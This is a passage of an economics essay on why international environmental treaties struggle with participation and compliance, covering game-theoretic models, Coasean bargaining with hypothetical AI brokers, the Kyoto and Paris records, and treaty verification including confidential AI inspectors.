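All the models so far assume that members do whatever is best for the group, so each must treat a dollar of damage to another member as a dollar of damage to itself. Relaxing this demanding requirement produces shallow treaties. Barrett predicted that treaties would be, in the words of a column on the economics website VoxEU, "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models agreements whose members can give each other's interests less weight than their own. It compares the Kyoto Protocol to an agreement with a weight close to one, meaning nearly equal weight, and the Paris Agreement to one with a much lower weight. Members give up less when the weight is low, so more countries join. In the model, these loose agreements produce more welfare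 than tight ones, although they end sooner.

Applying such a weight to the FAO's ten countries shows why. If members give each other's interests a weight of 2/9 instead of 1, all ten join, and each removes 120 units, the same as each member of the stable treaty of three. Net benefits are 102,000, up from 57,200 under the small treaty, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. The broad treaty captures 40% of the possible gain, compared with the small treaty's 12%.

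A shallow treaty with many members still achieves little. With 100 countries and a weight low enough to bring them all in, each country removes only three times as much as it would alone, when the best amount would be 100 times as much. The treaty captures 4% of the possible gain, which is more than thirty times what the small, deep treaty achieves.

Some evidence from real treaties fits this pattern. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, counted 186 parties to the undemanding United Nations climate convention, but only 38 countries that originally accepted emission ceilings under Kyoto. A European and North American convention on air pollution had 48 parties, while the Helsinki Protocol, which required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, had 22.

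Finus also cites studies suggesting that states' cuts under Kyoto, the Montreal Protocol and two sulphur treaties were close to what they would have chosen anyway. These studies have to estimate what states would have done without a treaty, so their evidence that the treaties were shallower than they looked is stronger than their evidence of how much shallower.

### Countries that look ahead

In the basic model, a country thinking of leaving assumes all the other members will stay. A farsighted country would consider who might leave next. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2015), in *International environmental agreements*, find that treaties among farsighted countries can be much larger than in some of the earlier models.

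The linear example with c = 2.5 illustrates the reasoning. In a treaty of six, each member gains 3.5. If one left, it would gain 5 as long as the other five stayed. But those five would then gain only 2.5 each, and each would also do better to leave if departures stopped at the stable size of three. The first country to leave would end up with 3, less than it had as a member, so it stays, and six is a stable size after all. By the same reasoning, treaties of nine, twelve and so on can hold, up to 99 of the 100 countries.

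The threats in this argument are plausible, because each departure benefits the country that leaves. But the argument depends heavily on what governments believe. A country would leave the treaty of six if it expected one of the 94 outsiders to take its place, because it would then expect to gain 6. It would also leave if it cared mainly about the years before the others followed it out. Large treaties are therefore possible when governments look ahead, but they aren't the natural outcome.

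*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) models countries that invest in green technology as well as cutting emissions, and treaty members that negotiate how long the treaty will last. A country that has built many wind farms will have to accept deeper cuts at the next round of talks, because it can make them more cheaply. Countries therefore invest less when talks are approaching, which economists call a hold-up problem.

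The hold-up problem discourages free riding. Harstad explains that if an expected member stays away, the others assume it will join the next talks, so they sign a treaty for a single period instead of locking in a poor agreement for many years. Because new talks are so close, they invest little, and the absentee suffers from the extra pollution too. If it joins, they sign a long treaty and all invest. Under some conditions, every country takes part and the outcome is the best possible.

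This works only if the treaty covers emissions but not investment. If it also covered investment, a short treaty would do no damage, so countries would lose little by staying out and only a few would join. Harstad therefore thinks leaving investment out of the Kyoto Protocol was not necessarily a mistake.

The model assumes, though, that members are bound for the full term they agreed to, whereas Canada left Kyoto. It also has several equilibria, with treaties of different sizes. Harstad suggests that likely members could announce a target number of participants to help them settle on the largest treaty. A go-between could plausibly help countries choose between possible treaties.

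In Karp and Sakamoto's model, countries can't make long commitments. Any country can reopen the talks in any period, and chance determines which stable treaty comes next. A member of a large treaty might reopen the talks in the hope of being an outsider next time, but the new treaty may be small and useless, so the member stays if it doubts that another large treaty will follow soon. If governments are too pessimistic, though, they will settle for a mediocre treaty because they expect nothing better. Eugen Kovač and Robert Schmidt get large treaties in a related way, by assuming that a defection leads to a damaging delay before the countries can reach a long-term agreement.

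These models make it much harder to argue that large treaties are impossible in theory. In them, failure is only one of a range of possible outcomes, which depend on how patient countries are and what they expect.

Other dynamic models let membership change over time. In Colombo and colleagues' model, a treaty with a fixed final date gains members as that date approaches, while a treaty with no final date keeps a constant membership. The linear model may explain the growth. As the end nears, a contribution has less time to produce benefits, so b falls relative to c and it takes more members to make contributing worthwhile. If so, the growth would be another case of the paradox, since the treaty would be largest when it had the least benefit left to produce. In Rubio and Ulph's 2007 model, by contrast, members leave as the pollutant accumulates.

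### Several treaties at once

This analysis also assumes a single treaty. The VoxEU column describes work by Dritan Osmani and Richard Tol that allows for two. They find that a second treaty helps noticeably when few countries are involved, but hardly at all when there are many. In the linear example with c = 2.5, two treaties with three members each would include six out of seven countries, but only six out of 100. Their result suggests that adding a second treaty suits regional problems such as acid rain better than climate change.

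Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, are more optimistic. In their repeated game, the world has two regions, each country can join only its own region's treaty, and two treaties can sustain more cooperation than one. Having two treaties makes punishment more believable because countries in one region can stop cooperating for a while without disrupting cooperation in the other.

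There could in principle be many more than two treaties. In the linear example, 33 separate treaties of three would include 99 of the 100 countries and capture 99% of the possible gain. Each would be stable, because if any member left, its two partners would stop cutting. But every country would still prefer to be the one left over, and each member would gain only 0.5 from its own treaty. If negotiating and running a treaty cost each member more than that, none of the 33 would form.

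## Would cheaper bargaining bring everyone in?

Ronald Coase's argument about easy bargaining is now known as the Coase theorem, though Coase argued from numerical examples and another economist, George Stigler, called the result a theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) counts it among the most influential and controversial economic ideas since the Second World War. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives a modern version: voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, one that leaves no possible gain unused, if property rights are clear and perfectly enforced, everyone has complete information, and negotiation costs nothing.

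Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, illustrates the theorem with a steel mill that pollutes a laundry. At full output, the mill might earn $100,000 and the laundry nothing. At half output, the mill might earn $75,000 and the laundry $50,000. If the laundry pays the mill $37,500 to halve its output, each ends up $12,500 better off. A broker that made such talks free would be useful, because the laundry gains nothing by staying away. Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that Coase's own examples all involved two parties and a harm, so free riding never arose.

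Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier economists overlooked part of what "voluntary" means. People first decide whether to take part, and then only those who join bargain. The participants may reach a perfect deal among themselves, but they cannot make those who stay out pay.

### Three towns and a perfect broker

Suppose three towns on a river would each gain $1 million from a flood barrier that costs $1.5 million. An AI broker charges nothing and always finds the best deal for the towns that come to the talks, and those towns split the cost equally.

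| Towns at the talks | Do they build the barrier? | Gain to each town present | Gain to each absent town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | Yes | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 3 | Yes | $500,000 | – |

If all three towns plan to come, any one of them could gain $1 million instead of $500,000 by staying at home. An arrangement in which two towns pay and the third benefits without paying is stable, because if either payer left, there would be no barrier. But there are three such arrangements, and each town prefers the one in which the other two pay.

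If the towns cannot settle who pays, each may leave its attendance to chance. Let p be the probability that a town attends. A town at the talks gains $250,000 if one of the other two comes, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and $500,000 if both come, which has probability p². Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is therefore 0.25 × 2p(1 − p) + 0.5p², or 0.5p. A town that stays at home gains $1 million only if both of the others attend, so its expected gain is p². The two are equal when p is 1/2. At least two towns then turn up half the time, so the towns build the barrier only half the time, although it is always worth building and the broker never makes a mistake. (The towns could also be stuck in an equilibrium in which nobody ever attends.)

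The broker could do better by drawing lots before the talks and publicly naming two towns to attend. Each would know that the barrier depended on it and would gain $250,000 by coming, so neither would have a reason to stay away. This works because two towns can pay for the whole barrier. In the earlier example with 100 countries, lots could decide which three joined the treaty, but the other 97 would still pollute.

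### Larger groups

Dixit and Olson's model also has a good that the group either buys or does not. Wakayama and Yamato (2019) report in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* that Dixit and Olson found by simulation that people become less likely to take part as the group grows. Adding towns to the flood barrier example shows how quickly participation can fall. In the table, the barrier always costs half its total value to the towns, and each town again leaves its attendance to chance.

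| Towns | Cost of the barrier | Fewest towns that would pay for it | Chance that each attends | Chance that they build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | $2.5 million | 3 | 27% | 13% |
| 7 | $3.5 million | 4 | 18% | 2.4% |
| 9 | $4.5 million | 5 | 13% | 0.35% |

The attendance rates come from one equation. If the barrier costs C million dollars and M is the fewest towns that would pay for it, then (M − C) times the probability that exactly M towns attend must equal C times the probability that more than M attend. With nine towns, a town whose attendance gets the barrier built gains only $100,000. If five others attend anyway, a town that joins them pays $750,000 for a barrier it would have got for nothing.

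### Cleverer rules

A broker does not have to split costs equally. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published a solution to the free-rider problem in 1977, and economists have since designed many procedures, called mechanisms, that lead selfish participants to pay for the right amount of a public good. Saijo and Yamato (2001) object in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* that these procedures assume everyone takes part.

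In Saijo and Yamato's example, two people have 10 units of wealth each, and each wants to spend 60% of it privately and 40% on a public good. If both take part, each contributes 4 units, both enjoy 8 units of the public good, and each scores 6.73 on their measure of well-being. If one stays away, the other still contributes 4. The one who stays away keeps all 10 units, enjoys the 4 units of the public good, and scores 6.93.

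Saijo and Yamato prove that no mechanism satisfying some mild conditions can always make it worthwhile for everyone to take part. For two people, the main condition is that someone who takes part alone gets the outcome that is best for them. For three or more, the mechanism must treat identical participants alike and be efficient for those who take part. The result doesn't depend on a particular theory of how people behave inside the mechanism, so it would apply to an AI broker that met the conditions.

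But everyone may still take part in some cases, even though the theorem shows that this can't be guaranteed. If the two people wanted to spend only 40% of their wealth privately, both would take part. With three people, the public good has to be worth about 80% of everyone's spending before all three will take part. The figure for 100 people is 99.8%, according to Saijo and Yamato's formula.

Better deals can even reduce participation. Wakayama and Yamato compare an efficient mechanism with a crude one in which each participant chooses how much to contribute. With two people who want to spend 70% of their wealth privately, each joins with probability 95% under the efficient mechanism and 90% under the crude one. But as the group grows, the crude mechanism comes to attract more people than the efficient one. If the group is large enough and the public good valuable enough, the crude mechanism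 also provides more of the good on average and leaves people better off.

The likely reason is that the efficient mechanism requires much larger contributions. If ten people take part, each gives 3 of their 10 units, compared with about 0.4 under the crude mechanism. Shallow treaties attract more members for much the same reason.

### Shutting outsiders out

Defenders of the Coase theorem can reply that public goods don't meet its conditions, because nobody has the right to exclude people who don't pay. Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore examine goods whose owners can exclude outsiders, and find that some people still stay out of the bargaining.

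They imagine two families on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families buy the high-quality cable together and share the gain equally, each gains 8.

Suppose instead that one family refuses to join, knowing it can negotiate for access later. Once the cable is in place, the two families would split the value of that access equally. The other family would gain 4 by buying the better cable and 5 by buying the worse one, so it buys the worse one. The family that refused then pays 10 for access worth 20, so it gains 10 instead of the 8 it would have gained by cooperating.

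The owners could threaten never to sell access to the family that refused, but the threat is not believable because they would gain by selling once they have the cable. A faster broker would also make that later sale easier, so it would not discourage the family from waiting.

*Confining the Coase Theorem*, a later paper by Paltseva and Ellingsen, studies people who can sign contracts before they act. With two people, the outcome is efficient even if participation is voluntary. (The island families do worse because they can bargain again after one of them has bought the cable.) With more than two, in some situations every equilibrium the paper considers provides too little of a public good. One remedy is for a group, instead of individuals, to own the assets that matter. Dixit and Olson propose a form of coercion. Both remedies take away some of the freedom to stay out, which states have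 been reluctant to give up.

### Trying again

If talks fail, people can try again, and this could eventually bring everyone in. But full attendance might be fragile. Dixit and Olson find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and the efficient equilibrium does not survive even very small transaction costs.

Suppose only two of the three towns come. They could build the barrier for $750,000 each, or adjourn until the third comes and pay $500,000 each. If they expect it to come next time, they adjourn. The third town then gains nothing by staying away, so it might as well come at once.

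Now suppose there are 100 towns and the barrier costs $49.5 million. If 99 turn up, they can pay $500,000 each now, or wait for the last town and pay $495,000 each. Waiting saves each town only $5,000. If another meeting would cost a town more than that in officials' time, or if the delay would reduce the project's value by slightly more than 1%, the 99 go ahead. The absent town saves $495,000, so every town would like to be the one that stays away.

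AI agents could reconvene in seconds for a few cents, so it would be worth waiting even for a small saving. But the 99 towns wait only if they expect the last one to come. If they believe it never will, they do better to build the barrier without it, however cheap another meeting is.

A town could encourage that belief by leaving the talks for good. Ellingsen and Paltseva accept that enough rounds of bargaining can produce an efficient outcome if a refusal lasts for only one round. They reject that assumption because they think bargaining is voluntary only if people are free to walk out until after the group has decided. AI tools that let a party bind itself could make walking out more convincing.

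Okada is more optimistic. In an example with four people, each has $100, and every dollar contributed to a public good is worth 40 cents to each of them. If all contribute everything, each ends up with $160. If one stays away and the others contribute everything, the absentee has $220 and the others have $120 each. The absentee's contribution would still add $60 to the group's total, so the four have a reason to renegotiate. If they share that gain equally, the absentee ends up with $235 and the others with $135 each.

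Renegotiation then makes the outcome efficient, but it also rewards the person who held out. Even so, Okada proves that an equilibrium exists in which everyone takes part from the start, if the talks are very unlikely to break down. Hirai and Shinohara (2024), in *Voluntary participation in a negotiation on providing public goods and renegotiation opportunities*, also find that many people, and sometimes everyone, take part when renegotiation is possible. They suggest that this result may fit recent voluntary projects to manage international rivers.

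These results are the best theoretical support for the claim that cheap bargaining can bring everyone in, since an AI broker could keep talks open almost indefinitely. But Okada assumes that the parties can sign binding contracts at no cost, and governments seldom have a court that could enforce such contracts.

### What people do in the laboratory

People free ride somewhat less than Dixit and Olson's model predicts. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested the model in a laboratory, where subjects first decided whether to take part and those who did then bargained over a public good. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than the model predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting people talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate on the efficient outcome,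 which is discouraging for a broker that only carries messages.

One possible explanation is that people dislike being exploited. Okada cites an experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues in which groups of four could set up an institution to provide a public good. They were reluctant to set one up if anyone stayed out, and about 75% of the institutions they set up included all four. Saijo and Yamato also report that cooperation emerged in their earlier experiments because people were spiteful.

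An AI delegate that considered only its principal's gain might accept a deal that a person would reject because someone else was free riding. If so, delegates could weaken one deterrent to free riding, the risk that others will refuse the deal. People's dislike of being exploited could also make it hard for a broker to choose by lot who contributes.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found that, as the theory predicts, few people joined a coalition whose rules made members take full account of one another's benefits.

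### Secrets

Private information causes a separate problem, which remains even if everyone joins the negotiations. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that private information can make some losses unavoidable. Ellingsen and Paltseva note that economists then added complete information to the theorem's conditions.

For example, two towns are considering a bridge that costs $100,000. It is worth either $90,000 or $20,000 to each town, with equal probability, and only that town knows which. The bridge is worth building unless both values are low. A neutral broker wants to build the bridge whenever it is worthwhile, and asks each town how much the bridge is worth to it.

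- A low-value town gets a bridge only when the other town's value is high, which is half the time. The bridge is then worth $20,000 to it, so it will pay at most $10,000 on average.
- A high-value town always gets a bridge if it is honest. If it pretended to have a low value, it would get one only half the time and lose $45,000 of benefit on average. The broker therefore can't charge it more than $45,000 above what a low-value town pays, or $55,000 in all.
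- Since each town is equally likely to have either value, the two together pay at most $65,000 on average. But the broker wants to build the bridge three-quarters of the time, at an average cost of $75,000.

No way of dividing the cost makes up the missing $10,000. Without outside money, the broker must give up at least a third of the worthwhile deals between a high-value town and a low-value one. Otherwise, a high-value town gains by lying.

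Rafael Rob in 1989, and George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite in 1990, showed that under mild conditions the chance of a deal falls towards zero as the group gets larger. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey looked for the best go-between for a group whose members must have reason to report honestly and follow its instructions. They found that in large groups a very simple procedure could fill this role, so a more intelligent broker may have little to add.

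Sealed hardware would keep a town's answer secret but would not ensure that it was true. An AI broker could avoid this problem only if it did not have to rely on the parties' reports. For instance, it might estimate the value of a bridge from traffic records. But how much a government would concede in climate talks is partly a political judgement, which is much harder to check.

### Deals among those who come

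An AI broker would still be useful to parties that are willing to talk. Suppose human negotiators reach a deal only 60% of the time when at least two of the three towns attend. That reduces the gains from attending and from staying away by the same proportion, so each town still attends half the time, and the towns build the barrier 30% of the time. A perfect broker would raise this to 50%.

Cheaper bargaining would also help if attending the talks were expensive. If attending cost each town $50,000, a town would attend with a probability of at most 36%, and the towns would build the barrier at most 30% of the time, even with a perfect broker. If it cost more than $62,500, leaving attendance to chance would no longer be an equilibrium, and no town would come unless they could settle who should pay. Removing the cost would again raise the chance of building the barrier to 50%.

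Making attendance easier could also change who is heard. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) shows that when attending a meeting is burdensome, few people come, and those who do hold extreme positions. If everyone could send a software delegate with very little effort or expense, people with moderate views would have less reason to stay away.

The case for AI brokers is strongest in disputes between two parties, such as the mill and the laundry, or the family and the delivery truck in Krier's essay. Even there, the technology cannot remove every obstacle, because parties can create transaction costs on purpose, which Barry, Hatfield and Kominers study in *Coasean Keep-away*. A company that does not want to negotiate with its neighbours can instruct its agent not to answer.

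## Do treaties fail through cheating or through countries staying out?

AI systems might become very good at catching governments that secretly break their promises. That would help a treaty whose members cheat, but not one that countries refuse to join, leave openly, or join by promising only what they would have done anyway. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement are useful evidence of which problem matters most, because neither had strong penalties.

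### Kyoto

Governments adopted the *Kyoto Protocol* in December 1997. It limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to an average of 5% below their 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. The targets below come from *Targets for the first commitment period*, a summary by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC).

| Country | Target compared with 1990 | What it did |
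|---|---|---|
| 15 European Union members | −8% | Stayed, and divided the target among themselves |
| United States | −7% | Never ratified |
| Canada | −6% | Ratified, then left in December 2012 |
| Japan | −6% | Stayed, and bought permits abroad |
| Russia | 0% | Stayed, with a large surplus of permits |
| Australia | +8% | Ratified late, in 2007 |
| Iceland | +10% | Stayed, and relied on a special exemption |

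Each country received one permit for every tonne within its limit. A country that emitted more could buy spare permits from others, or credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries.

Under its minimum participation rule, the Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%. Once the United States refused to ratify, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 64%, or 47% without Russia, so Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol came into force in February 2005. The rule had kept the treaty from taking effect with only a few small emitters, but it did not require the United States, the largest emitter in the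 group, to join.

The American refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol was about the treaty's terms and had little to do with cheating. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit industrialised countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Inspections could not have reassured the senators, because the protocol set no limits for China or India to break.

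Canada did ratify, but its emissions rose far above its limit. It gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011 and left a year later, sixteen days before the period covered by its limit ended. The government said that buying enough permits to comply would have cost about C$14 billion. Canada left before anyone could apply the protocol's penalty, which required a country that exceeded its limit to make up the excess, plus another 30%, in the next period and barred it from selling permits in the meantime.

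*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examined the final emissions data for the 36 countries that stayed in the treaty and took full part, and found that all of them complied. Nine had emitted more than their limits at home and used permits and credits to cover the difference.

Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* reports slightly less perfect compliance. UN data showed Ukraine in breach and Iceland 3.3 million permits short, though Iceland's government expected an exemption for large renewable-powered plants in small countries to cover its shortfall. Ukraine's emissions had more than halved since 1990, so its problem was presumably in its accounts.

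The more serious doubt is about how much the limits required countries to cut. Together, the countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of this to "hot air", meaning permits that Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries didn't need because their industries had shrunk after 1990. At the end of the period, Russia alone had about 5.8 billion spare permits.

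If the United States and Canada had taken part, the surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes a year smaller. Shishlov and colleagues point out that neither this nor the loss of the hot air would by itself have put the group over its combined limit. But simple subtraction suggests that both together would have produced a shortfall of about 0.8 billion tonnes a year. The good record therefore depended on generous limits for some countries and on two others staying out.

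Estimates of Kyoto's effect on emissions differ because nobody can observe what countries would have emitted without it. In 2012 Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that the protocol had reduced emissions within the countries with limits by about 7%, but they found no reduction in those countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods. Some of the pollution had apparently moved abroad, a shift known as leakage.

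In a 2017 paper, Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler compared large emitters that had emission limits with weighted combinations of countries that had no limits but whose emissions had previously followed a similar path. They found very little evidence that the limits reduced emissions. Both results suggest that near-perfect compliance did little for the atmosphere.

### Paris

Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which requires much less of its members. Each country chooses its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. It must report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to achieve its pledge, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone.

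The agreement's collective goal is more ambitious, to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) notes that many treaties contain ambitious goals with little legal force, but that few researchers have examined whether such goals in environmental treaties change policy.

Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement would not meet its goals even if fully carried out. The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and that fully carrying out the pledges would reduce this to between 2.3°C and 2.5°C. Perfect compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming but still leave the world 0.8 to 1.0°C above the agreement's more ambitious goal of 1.5°C. By this rough measure, weak pledges are about twice as large a problem as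 unkept ones. Most of the gap between policies and pledges is not cheating, since many pledges are for 2030 or 2035 and governments still have time to adopt the necessary policies.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, but the agreement's notice rules delayed it until November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

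In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the underlying UN climate convention, which it had joined in 1992. Withdrawal takes effect one year after formal notice, so the country was still legally a party in early December 2026. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so the United States would have to be in the convention before a future president could return it to Paris.

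*Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations* (Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont, 2026) argues that every major emitter hesitates to act decisively unless others act first. If that is right, many governments would do more if they could move together and trust one another to follow through, and good verification would help. This argument explains the weak pledges better than it explains the American withdrawals, since the United States could have stayed in and pledged almost nothing. Its changes of course followed changes of president, a factor the standard treaty models leave out.

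### What a good compliance record means

Scholars were arguing about what high compliance means well before the Paris Agreement. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett describes the two sides and thinks both overlooked something.

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that states comply with most of their treaty obligations most of the time. When they fail, it is often because they lack staff, money or technical skill, or because the treaty's wording is unclear. Punishment does not help with such problems and may make them worse. If they are right, AI could usefully assist governments, for example by helping a small ministry compile its emissions accounts.

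George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because treaties require so little. States may keep modest commitments without the threat of punishment, but they would need that threat to keep demanding ones.

The earlier example with ten countries shows how both sides could draw different conclusions from the same record. A country gains $7 billion by secretly breaking a promise to stop polluting, but only $2.1 billion by secretly breaking a promise to cut pollution by 30%. Suppose a government caught cheating loses $4 billion because others stop trusting it. Every country would then keep the 30% promise but break the promise to stop completely. Someone who saw only the 30% treaty would find perfect compliance and might conclude that countries would keep deeper promises too.

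Barrett objects that this debate ignores participation. A state can lawfully leave a treaty by giving proper notice, and it then has nothing to comply with. He argues that compliance and participation have to be solved together, and that participation is harder. A member that cheats can plausibly gain no more than it would by behaving as an outsider. So if other countries can credibly threaten a punishment large enough to stop a member from leaving, the same threat can also deter it from cheating.

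But a country may cheat in secret, whereas everyone can see it leave, so Barrett's conclusion holds only if the others are likely to detect cheating. The table applies this to the ten countries. It assumes that a government caught cheating still loses $4 billion and that the other nine keep making their cuts regardless of what one country does.

| What a country loses by leaving | Chance that others catch a cheat | Deepest cut countries will keep making |
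|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 14% |
| $1 billion | 100% | 14% |
| $4 billion | 50% | 29% |
| $4 billion | 100% | 57% |

When countries lose little by leaving a treaty, perfect inspectors make no difference, because countries would leave any treaty that required cuts of more than 14%. Perfect inspectors double the cut that a treaty can require when countries lose as much by leaving as by being caught cheating. Better verification therefore helps most in treaties that already have some way to keep their members.

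Barrett criticises Kyoto's negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables instead of first asking what they could enforce. Before the protocol came into force, he warned that it might never do so or might not last. It did come into force, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand accepted no limits for its second period, which began in 2013.

### Evidence from many treaties

Two climate treaties are a small sample. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to assess treaties in general by collecting every quantitative study of their effects. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results, and that the analysis covered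 53 treaties.

The team converted the results to a common statistical scale and compared six kinds of treaty. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* also examined four features that negotiators can choose to include: mechanisms for enforcement, complaints, oversight and transparency. It found that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results.

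This result seems to count against AI inspectors, which would mainly provide oversight and transparency. But the transparency provisions in existing treaties often require little more than reports from governments, which can leave out whatever they want to hide. An inspector able to find what the reports omit might achieve more, though the result suggests that information has little effect when nobody acts on it.

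There are other reasons for caution. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some treaties rigorously enough to tell whether they worked. The common scale measures how clearly an effect stands out from statistical noise, so a small effect measured precisely can score higher than a large one measured roughly. Governments also choose which treaties to join and which to give enforcement powers, and they may add penalties mainly where they already intend to cooperate.

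Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than studies that measured it from ratification, and studies that measured it from entry into force found none. Hoffman thinks treaties work mainly because the negotiations change what governments regard as normal, and much less through legal obligation. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change their policies.

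In *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, Böhmelt uses data on international environmental organisations from 2008 to 2018 and finds that those which better meet their stated objectives also tend to see more improvement in the environment. This correlation should not exist if all the objectives were empty, but it could arise because easier problems lead to both good compliance and a cleaner environment.

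### Where better checking would help

Verification is most useful when each side would accept a deal if it were sure the other would keep it. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

Climate treaties do not fit that description very well, because power stations, steelworks and oil imports are hard to hide and governments publish statistics on them. Governments have sometimes argued over checking, as at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where the United States wanted international scrutiny of China's pledges and China resisted. AI could improve estimates of emissions from forests or leaking gas pipelines, which are much harder to measure than emissions from burning coal. But the largest failures under Kyoto and Paris were public. Canada, for example, announced in December 2011 that it would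 withdraw from Kyoto, so other governments did not need AI to learn its intentions.

The case for better monitoring is stronger in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes two attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their nuclear forces. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, on similar limits, led to an agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that the difference was satellite surveillance, which had improved enough by then for each side to watch the other's missiles from space. Better monitoring seems to have made that agreement possible, and AI that could extract more information from satellite images might do the same for other weapons.

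### When checking is dangerous

Satellites let each superpower observe the other without entering its territory. When outside observation is not enough, a state must open its bases, factories or records, and a rival may learn things there that would help it in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main reason arms control is rare.

In their model, one state can arm and its rival can respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal needs inspections thorough enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not so revealing that the rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Suppose inspectors must catch 70% of violations to deter cheating, but access that lets them catch more than 50% exposes the state to attack. No deal is possible, although both sides would be better off with one. If a new procedure let inspectors catch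 up to 80% without exposing the state, any level of inspection between 70% and 80% would work.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct international inspectors. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the invasion followed in 2003.

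The great powers faced the same difficulty between the world wars. They agreed to limit large warships, which take years to build in open shipyards where spies can count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because a factory that makes civilian aircraft can soon switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have told which it was making. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

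Coe and Vaynman support these accounts with captured recordings, cabinet papers and other documents, which makes it hard to dismiss the fear of inspections as an excuse. Their cases are better evidence that the trade-off can prevent a deal than of how often it does. The arms races they discuss account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but other obstacles could also have stopped some of the agreements.

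### An inspector that cannot leak

The confidential AI auditors described earlier could avoid this trade-off. Coe and Vaynman consider the same idea with a human third party as the inspector. In principle, this removes the problem because the inspector can see everything and the rival learns only the verdict.

In their model, if inspections reveal nothing useful in war, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because a state can safely open itself up until its rival would be certain to notice a violation. This is probably the best theoretical argument for AI verification. However, the model has only two states, which can respond directly to each other, and no outsiders who benefit without contributing. In the example with ten countries, the countries polluted even though everyone could already see who was doing it.

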